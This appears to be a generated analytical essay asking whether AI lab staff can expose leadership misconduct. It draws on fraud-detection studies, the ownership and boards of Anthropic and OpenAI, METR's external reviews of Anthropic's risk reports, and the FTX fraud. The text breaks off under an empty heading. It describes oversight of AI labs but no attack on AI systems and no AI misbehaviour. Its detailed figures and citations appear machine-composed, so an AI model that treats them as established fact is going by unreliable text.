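# How far AI lab employees can be trusted as a check on leadership misconduct

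## The argument that staff would know and would speak up

Outsiders see little of how the leaders of AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind behave, such as what a chief executive tells the board or which test results go into a published safety report. Employees see much more. Many people therefore reason that if the leaders were dishonest, the staff would know and some of them would say so. Since hardly any staff do, these people conclude that the leaders are probably trustworthy. Some observers drew this conclusion in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had just dismissed.

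Spelled out, the argument rests on four conditions:

1. Access: employees can see the facts that would reveal misconduct.
2. Recognition: those who see the facts understand that they amount to misconduct.
3. Reporting: those who understand this tell someone, inside or outside the company.
4. Effect: somebody with the power to act hears the report and acts on it.

A whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, has met the first three conditions. Staff work as a check on their leaders only if all four hold, and that is less likely than any one of them holding. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all four hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

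A lab has thousands of employees, and only one of them needs to speak. Their number helps less if they share reasons to stay quiet, and it doesn't help if only a few of them know about the misconduct. If ten people know about a fraud and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one comes forward is 89%. But ten colleagues with the same boss, the same contract and shares in the same company don't decide independently, because whatever keeps one of them quiet probably keeps the others quiet too. And if only the chief executive and the head of finance know about a false statement, it makes no difference whether the company employs fifty people or five thousand.

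There is also a case that AI staff are better placed than most to notice misconduct and speak up. Brookings, the Washington think tank, published the argument that employees have less ego at stake in changing their minds than leaders do and less reason to maximise the share price, are closest to the technology, and may be readier to make sacrifices for their values. People arguing online about Anthropic also say that it employs many people who left OpenAI in protest at its leaders' conduct. These employees have already shown that they will walk out, and a conspiracy would be hard to keep up around them.

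The older case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is less encouraging about the fourth condition. *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (Winecoff, 2024) recounts that some employees raised concerns about the fraudulent accounting, and that leadership responded with either disinterest or retaliation. The company carried on even though these employees had the access, recognised the problem and reported it.

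### Who owns and runs the labs

Until recently, almost every independent AI lab was a private company that did not have to publish its accounts. Google DeepMind, as part of a listed company, was the exception. But SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June but had made no final decision on timing. Large technology companies also own shares in Anthropic, with Amazon holding nearly 15% and Google about 14%, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

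Labs pay their staff partly in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price. While a company is private, staff mostly turn these into cash through tender offers, which are share sales that the company arranges. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. OpenAI had earlier brought in outside investors as buyers, but in August 2026 it used its own money to buy about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to 赵 in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*.

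The sums at Anthropic are larger still. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, calculated that its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the listing price, or roughly $44 million each. A few hundred early employees hold a great deal of that, so the average is misleading. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the typical holding much nearer $10 million than $44 million. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so most of this wealth still depends on the share price. The Brookings point that employees have less reason to care about the stock is therefore harder to accept at Anthropic than at an ordinary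 company.

The boards are unusual as well. Directors of an ordinary American company answer mainly to its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and can remove a majority of the board. However, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes on a few limited matters.

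Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Staff who trust their leaders could therefore use their votes to help those leaders defeat the one body set up to be independent of them, which is an odd position for a workforce that outsiders regard as a check.

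OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still appoints the board of the company that runs its business. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios called Anthropic's public benefit duty "a bigger deal" for investors than OpenAI's foundation.

Finally, these companies are young and have grown fast. Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that Anthropic was five years old when it listed. Even if it had hired its 5,300 people at a steady pace, half would have been there for less than three years, and growing companies usually hire faster as they go. Most staff therefore have no first-hand memory of what the leaders promised in the early days.

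### What counts as misconduct

Leadership misconduct means deception, lawbreaking or breach of binding duties by the people who run a company. It does not include bad judgement or policies that many people outside the company dislike. The table lists five kinds of misconduct that matter at an AI lab, with invented cases and the things most easily confused with each kind.

| Kind | Misconduct | Bad judgement | A policy staff openly share |
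| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading investors | Executives present revenue figures they know to be false | Executives forecast growth in good faith and miss | The company accepts years of losses and tells investors so |
| Deceiving the board | The chief executive tells directors that a safety review took place when it did not | The chief executive fails to see that an incident was serious enough to mention | Staff and chief executive both argue to the board for faster releases |
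| Misstating safety work | A published report leaves out failures in order to make a model look safe | The company runs weak tests and believes the results | The company releases a model and states the remaining risks |
| Breaking binding commitments | The company skips a test that a law or contract requires | Managers sign a contract without checking that they can meet its terms | The company openly changes a voluntary policy, with staff support |
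| Punishing critics | A manager dismisses an engineer for reporting a danger to a regulator | A manager loses track of a complaint | The company holds everyone to the same rules on trade secrets |

A well-known example of the last kind is from 2024, when OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the terms would have covered even criticism based entirely on public facts, and would have applied indefinitely. OpenAI apologised soon after the news broke and promised not to enforce the agreements.

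The word "binding" is the hardest to apply in practice. Many of the labs' safety promises are in policies that they wrote themselves and can rewrite. Openly dropping such a promise may be a bad decision and may disappoint people who joined because of it, but it breaches no binding duty unless a law or contract has made the promise enforceable. Falsely telling the public that the company kept the promise is deception, which counts as misconduct whether or not the promise was binding. The directors of a public benefit corporation do have a binding duty to balance several interests, but it leaves them so much discretion that an employee could rarely identify when somebody broke it.

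Many people outside the AI labs think that racing to build ever more powerful AI is itself reckless. People who feel strongly about this mostly don't apply for jobs at the labs, and those who do apply know what the company is for. Employees' silence about the race is therefore not evidence of whether it is wise. At most, staff could be a check on what leaders hide from them or from others.

Much of what might go wrong is also hard to classify as either honest or deceptive. Some people who know Anthropic well find it very implausible that its leaders are coordinating to deceive the staff. They worry instead about leaders who mean well but hold biased beliefs, or who report events selectively in ways that don't feel to them like lying. Selective reporting can become deception without anyone deciding to deceive, and it is much harder for a colleague to recognise than a forged document.

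### What a check does, and what an employee can vouch for

A check is anything that makes misconduct more likely to be found, stopped or deferred, and staff could be good at one of these without being any use for another. An engineer who leaks a suppressed test result exposes misconduct, but the model's release still goes ahead unless a board, court or regulator steps in. Employees can sometimes stop a plan themselves by refusing to work on it or threatening to leave together, but that takes far more people than a leak.

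Deterrence happens earlier, when leaders drop a dishonest plan because they expect somebody to expose it. Koch, an advocate of published whistleblowing policies quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, claims that good internal reporting systems both reduce misconduct and catch risks early. The reduction in misconduct is hard to verify from outside, because an absence of scandals could mean either that fear of exposure keeps leaders honest or that nobody has found out they are cheating. Fear of exposure can also make leaders more secretive without making them more honest, for instance if they let fewer people into important meetings.

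People who say they trust a lab's employees often confuse trusting them to tell the truth as they see it with trusting them to have seen anything if the leaders were lying. An engineer who trains models may say sincerely that she has never known the chief executive to mislead anyone. Her word counts for a lot on model training, but for almost nothing on what the chief executive told investors last month, because she wasn't there. Her obvious sincerity can make the statement more persuasive than it should be.

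Employees may also come to know less. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI systems take over more of a lab's research, employees may lose the firsthand knowledge they need to notice problems such as a violation of the company's own safety framework (its published rules for testing and handling dangerous models). It proposes training the AI systems to report misconduct as well.

### How much silence tells an outsider

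An outsider has to use signals, meaning observable behaviour such as employees signing a letter or resigning, to infer what is hidden. The value of a signal depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the leaders are honest divided by its probability if they are not.

Imagine 100 labs, of which 80 have honest leaders and 20 have dishonest ones. Suppose staff stay publicly loyal at 90% of the honest labs and 30% of the dishonest ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Then 72 honest labs and 6 dishonest ones have publicly loyal staff. An outsider who sees this loyalty at one lab, and knows nothing else about it, should raise the probability that its leaders are honest from 80% to 72 in 78, or about 92%.

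Now suppose dishonest leaders are just as good at winning loyalty, so that staff stay loyal at 90% of the dishonest labs too. The ratio is then 1. Loyal staff turn up at 72 honest labs and 18 dishonest ones, so 80% of the labs with loyal staff are honest, which was the outsider's starting estimate. The outsider learns nothing from the loyalty, even if it is real and nearly unanimous, because it is equally likely at an honest lab and a dishonest one.

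The four conditions affect the denominator of the ratio. If each has a four in five chance of being met, as in the earlier calculation, misconduct leads to an effective report about 40% of the time. If staff look loyal at the other 60% of dishonest labs, or 12 of the 20, then 72 of the 84 labs where staff look loyal are honest. Seeing loyalty therefore raises the outsider's estimate of the probability that leaders are honest from 80% to about 86%. Open complaint changes the estimate much more, lowering it from 80% to 50%, because it occurs at 8 honest labs, where somebody is mistaken or aggrieved, and at 8 dishonest ones.

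All these percentages are invented. The most important is how often people inside a dishonest company expose the dishonesty, which researchers have tried to measure for ordinary corporate fraud.

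## Who brings corporate fraud to light

The standard evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For each, they looked for the detector, the person or body that first brought the misconduct to light.

The researchers began with securities class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company for misleading them. Lawyers file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so most frauds that matter to investors lead to one. Baseless suits are a bigger problem than missed frauds. Out of 2,171 suits, the researchers kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and some special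 categories, which left 230. They also removed 14 where the company seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity, leaving 216.

The frauds are "alleged" because every case settled before a verdict. Directors' insurance doesn't pay out if a court finds that they committed fraud, so neither side wants a verdict. Some of the 216 cases probably involved gross negligence or honest mistakes, not fraud.

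To identify who detected each fraud, the researchers read about 800 news articles per case. A law student and at least one of the professors coded each case separately, and the professors coded everything again a year later. They looked for whoever set events in motion, who was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they name the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive who usually gets the credit. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the moments they picked, which suggests they mostly picked the right ones.

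Short sellers are investors who profit when a company's share price falls. They therefore gain from exposing fraud, but those who do so openly risk a lawsuit and lose access to the company. For this reason, the researchers also looked at how many shares investors had sold short in the three months before each fraud came out. If the number was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year, they credited the case to short sellers. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. The rule is generous, because investors can suspect a fraud and sell short without exposing it.

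In the original coding, the company's management or board revealed 74 of the 216 frauds (34%). Under the new rule, ten of those cases count as exposed by short sellers, which leaves 64 (30%) revealed by management or the board and 152 exposed by outsiders or employees. The table shows who exposed the 152. Its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, up to a cap that keeps a few enormous cases from dominating the results.

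| Detector | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
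| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees exposed the most cases of fraud, but only four more than short sellers, who are outsiders. Auditors and the SEC, which have a legal duty to look for fraud, together exposed about one case in six.

The 64 internal cases are only limited evidence in favour of staff, because the great majority of internal disclosures followed a change of management or a financial crisis. Often new leaders exposed what the old ones had done, when they had every reason to get the bad news out. Some of these disclosures may have begun with an employee complaining to the board, but the researchers credited the employee only where the threat of exposure seemed to have forced the company to disclose.

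### Rewards and costs

Dyck and colleagues tested what makes someone more likely to be the one who detects a fraud. Standing to gain money raised the probability by 23 percentage points and standing to gain professionally raised it by 11.5 points, while having no direct access to inside information lowered it by 15 points. The disadvantage of being an outsider disappeared when they weighted cases by penalties. Outsiders seem to investigate when the scandal is big enough to be worth the effort, and a fraud at OpenAI or Anthropic would be a very big scandal.

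The effect of money is clearest in healthcare. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can collect between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for a large part of American healthcare, so employees there have a much better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%).

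Seventeen cases is a small number, but the difference is statistically significant at the 1% level. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to be detectors, so greater alertness to wrongdoing in those industries does not explain the difference. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, which would let more staff see what executives do. Industries with fewer layers did have more employee detectors, but allowing for this left the healthcare effect as large as before. The rewards did not seem to attract false accusations either, since the researchers' filters removed a smaller share of suits in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471).

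Three settled cases paid the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, although the money took five to ten years to arrive. Employees who can't claim such a reward get almost nothing. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried selling its shares short, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then took his information to a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and received only one small consulting contract. He also reported threats and a break-in at his home, and had to leave his home town.

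His experience was worse than most, but few of the other whistleblowers did well. The researchers looked closely at 27 cases of employee whistleblowing, in ten of which the employee stayed anonymous. Of the 17 named whistleblowers, 14 (82%) said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. George Galatis, an engineer who raised safety problems at Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* and still said he wouldn't do it again. About a third of the named whistleblowers had another motive, to avoid legal liability for a fraud they were close to. Coming forward didn't always protect them. Weston Smith, a vice president who exposed the fraud at HealthSouth, was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

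All these people presumably spoke up because they expected it to be worthwhile. Those who stayed quiet may well have faced worse consequences if they had spoken. Journalists have much less to fear. Three years after breaking a fraud story, 6% had moved to a lesser job, compared with 26% of similar colleagues.

Legal protection did less than financial rewards to get employees to report fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal and required listed companies to set up anonymous channels for complaints about accounting. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds in the sample before the Act and 13% after it. The second figure rests on only 5 of 38 cases, too few to conclude that protection backfired, but there is no sign that it helped. In 2010 Congress added rewards, allowing the SEC to pay people whose tips lead to large penalties for breaches of securities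 law.

### The frauds that nobody finds

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that were brought to light by someone other than management, not 17% of all frauds. The sample includes only discovered frauds, so it can't show how many stayed hidden, how many a board stopped before the public heard about them, or how many executives never dared to attempt.

Two other limitations of the study matter for AI labs. The researchers credited the media only when an article named no other source, but an employee might have secretly tipped off the journalist, so employees could have exposed a larger share of the frauds than the study found. The sample also includes only deception that hurt the shareholders of large listed companies, so it would have left out a chief executive who lied to a private lab's directors about a safety test.

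A later paper by the same researchers, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. When Andersen fell in 2002, its other clients came under much closer scrutiny because Andersen had audited them, not because anyone had evidence against a particular company. Frauds already under way at those companies therefore became more likely to come out.

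Suppose, with invented numbers, that frauds come to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at least 9% of the other companies were committing it, and normal scrutiny caught at most a third of them. The extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some frauds too, so the real proportion caught would be even lower. The researchers therefore call their result a lower bound on undetected fraud.

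"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" estimates that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in any given year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). The detection estimate rests on how much more fraud was found at Arthur Andersen's former clients, which faced closer scrutiny after the auditor collapsed, than at other companies. The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If Andersen was unusually tolerant and attracted companies with something to hide, part of the gap reflects extra fraud, and the normal detection rate is higher than a third.

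Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how often employees expose fraud at their company. Employees exposed the fraud in 26 of the 216 cases, or 12%. If a third of frauds come to light, employees expose about 4% of all frauds.

In the earlier example of 100 imaginary labs, 80 have honest leaders and 20 have dishonest ones. Staff would expose about one of the 20 dishonest labs. If staff never raise a false alarm, hearing nothing from them would raise the probability that a lab's leaders are honest from 80% to about 81%. Crediting staff with all 64 internal disclosures as well would greatly overstate their role, but even then they would expose only about 14% of frauds, and their silence would raise the probability to 82%. Hearing nothing from anybody, including staff, journalists, auditors and short sellers, would raise it to about 86%.

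This calculation is crude because it combines two studies with different methods and treats AI labs like large listed companies of twenty years ago. AI staff may well be more willing to speak up than employees of those companies were. But they would have to be about ten times as likely to expose their leaders to reach the 41% in the earlier example, where each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of holding.

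### Why other surveys make staff look better

People with more confidence in staff as a check often cite the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, a far larger sample than the American one. According to the 2024 edition, tips exposed 43% of cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees.

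That is a little over a fifth of all cases, nearly double the 12% in the American study. The two figures differ mainly because the sources count different crimes. Occupational fraud means using one's job to enrich oneself at the employer's expense, for instance by stealing stock or taking bribes from a supplier. In the 2024 edition, 89% of cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets and only 5% involved falsified accounts.

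The warning signs that ACFE lists in these cases include employees who refuse to take holidays (median loss $250,000) and employees who are unusually close to a supplier (median loss $300,000). The median penalty in the American class actions was $34 million.

When a purchasing manager takes bribes, the company is the victim, and its leaders want employees to report it to the company's hotline. When the leaders themselves are deceiving investors, reports to that hotline go to people who work for them. The ACFE figures are therefore good evidence that employees report colleagues who steal from the company, but weak evidence that they report the chief executive.

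### Auditors, short sellers and journalists at AI labs

If staff rarely expose their leaders, it matters who else is looking. This depends heavily on whether a lab has listed its shares.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its Form S-1, which took effect in time for the November listing. OpenAI hasn't listed yet, so it faces fewer of these outsiders than its main rivals.

A listed company must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing in early November showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The filing also contained new text about AI safety. Investors can sue over false statements in these filings, so a misleading sentence about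 safety that was once only embarrassing could now be securities fraud, at least if it mattered to the share price.

Auditors have a mixed record of exposing fraud. An audit confirms that the accounts are accurate using information the company supplies, and many auditors haven't seen looking for fraud as their job. They also have reasons not to look too hard. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who failed to expose one and a normal rate of 5% for large companies. Exposing a fraud also didn't noticeably help auditors win new clients.

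Auditors exposed 6% of the externally detected frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and 24% afterwards. The Act moved the power to hire and dismiss auditors from managers to independent directors, and it required closer checks on companies' internal controls. Other things changed around the same time, including the alarm that Andersen's collapse caused across the profession, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects. Still, a financial auditor would have a reasonable chance of finding out if a lab's leaders invented revenue, but no particular reason to notice if they suppressed the results of a safety test.

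Short sellers have a similar blind spot. They work mostly from public information, such as financial reports and industry trends, and they make money only if the truth lowers the share price. They could be quite good at spotting, say, a cloud contract that Anthropic had counted twice. But a lie to the board about how a model behaved in testing leaves little trace in the accounts, and investors might not care about it anyway. Short sellers are hardly a check on a lab that isn't publicly traded, because nobody can short its shares.

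Journalists can expose fraud at a company whether or not it is publicly traded. They do best in large cases, and they account for nearly a quarter of detections when cases are weighted by penalties. An outlet's prestige seems to matter, since 10 of the 11 frauds that daily news outlets exposed were in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. But journalists often depend on insiders. Vox broke the story of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements in 2024 with the help of former employees and leaked documents. In such cases, journalism is more a way for staff to act as a check on leadership than a separate check.

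The main check AI labs lack is routine inspection by an American industry regulator. In the American sample, industry regulators were agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can demand documents and often discover fraud while looking for something else.

### Evaluators with inside access

The labs' nearest equivalent to such an inspector is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit with no legal powers that tests advanced AI models and reviews what companies say about their risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

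METR has gone furthest at Anthropic, which publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material from the company to review the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic announced in mid-October that six METR staff had begun to receive this access, along with company hardware and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

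METR published three reviews of Anthropic that autumn, and each drew on material that the public could not see.

The review of 20 October was about misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their makers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They called the review relatively lightweight and expected later ones to have different terms. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change its conclusions.

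On 5 November METR published two more, one of them about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the private version added. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

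The distinction was important because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Calling this misconduct would overstate it, because the public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate and the company had shown METR the fuller version. It is closer to the selective reporting that worries some people who know Anthropic well, in which each statement is defensible but the overall impression is too reassuring. The employees who worked on the private version could have compared it with the public one in August. Outsiders learned about the difference in November, because METR had read both.

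The other document was METR's own measurement, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR's researchers. They tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

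In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. They had negotiated the right to say so, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, but readers who don't want to take Anthropic's word now have to take METR's. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

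Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no real check because it is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside if it were held to the standards that accountants have to meet.

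Gyges wrote this in September, before the three reviews came out. The two from November are evidence against the idea that METR merely approves whatever Anthropic shows it. In one, METR thought the company's models might already have crossed its own warning threshold, and in the other it told readers how much of the key evidence the company had redacted. The point about access is stronger. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its measurement, apart from free use of the models, so it has no fee to lose. But it can't do this work without access, so its position is rather like that of the auditors who lost their clients after exposing a fraud. It is too early to know what Anthropic would do if METR found something much worse.

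METR also has a narrower job than checking on leaders. It studies models, safeguards and the pace of research, so it might well catch leaders who misstated safety work. It could catch leaders who misled investors or punished a critic only if it came across the evidence by accident.

### The auditors promised to the White House

In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

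The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December, each company must have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies must set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

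These auditors could fill part of the gap that financial auditors and short sellers leave, because their subject is safety. They would also reach companies where METR has had less access than at Anthropic. The history of financial auditing suggests that it matters who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can, they will be in the same position as financial auditors before 2002, when managers chose the people who checked their accounts. It would be better to give an independent board committee the power to hire and fire them, though such a committee may be less independent at a company whose founders control most of the votes.

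The promises are also easy to meet formally because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who hasn't started work.

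## What insiders at fraudulent companies knew

Outside auditors and evaluators would matter much less if a company's own staff could see what its leaders were doing (the access condition). Past frauds are the best way to test whether this condition holds, because trials and bankruptcies open a company's files and put its people under oath.

Staff at a fraudulent company may have full knowledge, a fragment, or a suspicion, so the question of whether they knew rarely has a yes or no answer. A person with full knowledge knows what the leaders did and enough of the circumstances to rule out an innocent explanation. A person with a fragment knows something true and relevant, usually from their own work, that could still be innocent. A person with a suspicion distrusts the leaders, perhaps rightly, but can't point to a particular act. Suspicion and fragments don't always go together. Some of the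 people who most distrusted the founder of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had no evidence of a crime, while one of his developers saw an $8 billion debt to customers and kept trusting him for months.

Frauds also differ in how many people they need. FTX's needed about four and WorldCom's about half a dozen. Enron's probably needed dozens of executives, accountants and lawyers, and Wells Fargo's needed thousands of branch staff.

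### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran two companies. Alameda Research, which he co-founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, which he started in 2019, was an exchange where customers bought and stored it. FTX promised customers not to use their money, but Alameda spent it.

*Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), from FTX's bankruptcy, describes how Alameda got FTX customers' money. FTX directed customers to pay their deposits into bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda withdrew the money. FTX's software also gave Alameda privileges that no other customer had. It could run a negative balance, it had a $65 billion line of credit, and the software didn't automatically sell its holdings when it fell into debt. Customers lost about $8 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

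The first insiders to turn against Sam Bankman-Fried had only suspicions. In April 2018, when Alameda was a few months old, four executives called him to a meeting in Berkeley, offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. He stayed, and the four left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns* adds that Alameda mixed its trading capital with its operating funds, and that some staff didn't know how much money the firm had.

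FTX didn't exist yet, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, although with hindsight this looks like a description of FTX. The people who left told TIME that they had no "smoking gun" and had not expected a fraud on this scale. They had seen terrible accounting and a boss they thought dishonest. They didn't all agree even about that, and at least one of them was still baffled years later by how bad FTX's books turned out to be. Bankman-Fried said that they left because of personal disputes and low productivity, and that Alameda then fixed the problems they had raised.

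At least one investor also had suspicions. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm invested about $278 million in FTX and its American affiliate, testified that he had worried about how entangled FTX was with Alameda. He invested anyway, as Blockworks' *Co-founder Wang says FTX code allowed Alameda’s ‘unlimited withdrawals’* reports.

The walkout also took most of the people who had suspicions out of the company. About a dozen less experienced employees remained, and Bankman-Fried rebuilt the firm in Hong Kong with a few close allies. Later recruits would have learned what happened in 2018 only if somebody told them.

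By November 2022 Alameda had about 30 employees again. Late on the 8th its chief executive, Caroline Ellison, told colleagues in the Hong Kong office that FTX was short of customer money because Alameda had used it to repay loans. One of them, Christian Drappi, had been a developer at Alameda for more than a year and had not known. The next day Ellison told the rest of the staff, and an employee who had joined three days earlier secretly recorded her. *Inside the meeting where Caroline Ellison came clean to Alameda staff* (Weiss, 2023) describes the recording. Drappi asked who else had known. Ellison first avoided the question, then named four people: Bankman-Fried, herself, FTX's technology chief Gary Wang and its head of engineering Nishad Singh.

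Ellison may have had reasons to keep the list short, but investigators reached a similar conclusion. Cleary reports that the core of the fraud, the mixing and misuse of customer money, did not extend beyond a small group of executives. He relied on the trial and on the work of the bankrupt company's lawyers, who reviewed millions of pages of documents. Four could still be an undercount, because someone who only heard about the fraud in conversation would be very hard to find afterwards. Daniel (2023) reports in *FTX execs ‘joked internally’ about losing track of millions in assets* that FTX executives approved even transfers of tens of millions of dollars over messaging systems that left poor records or none.

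A few people could carry out the fraud because they needed little help. Wang testified that he wrote Alameda's privileges into the exchange's code himself. A former employee quoted by Daniel said the company would be finished if a bus hit either Singh or Wang. When only two people really understand the main system, hardly anyone else can notice what they have done to it.

### The people with fragments

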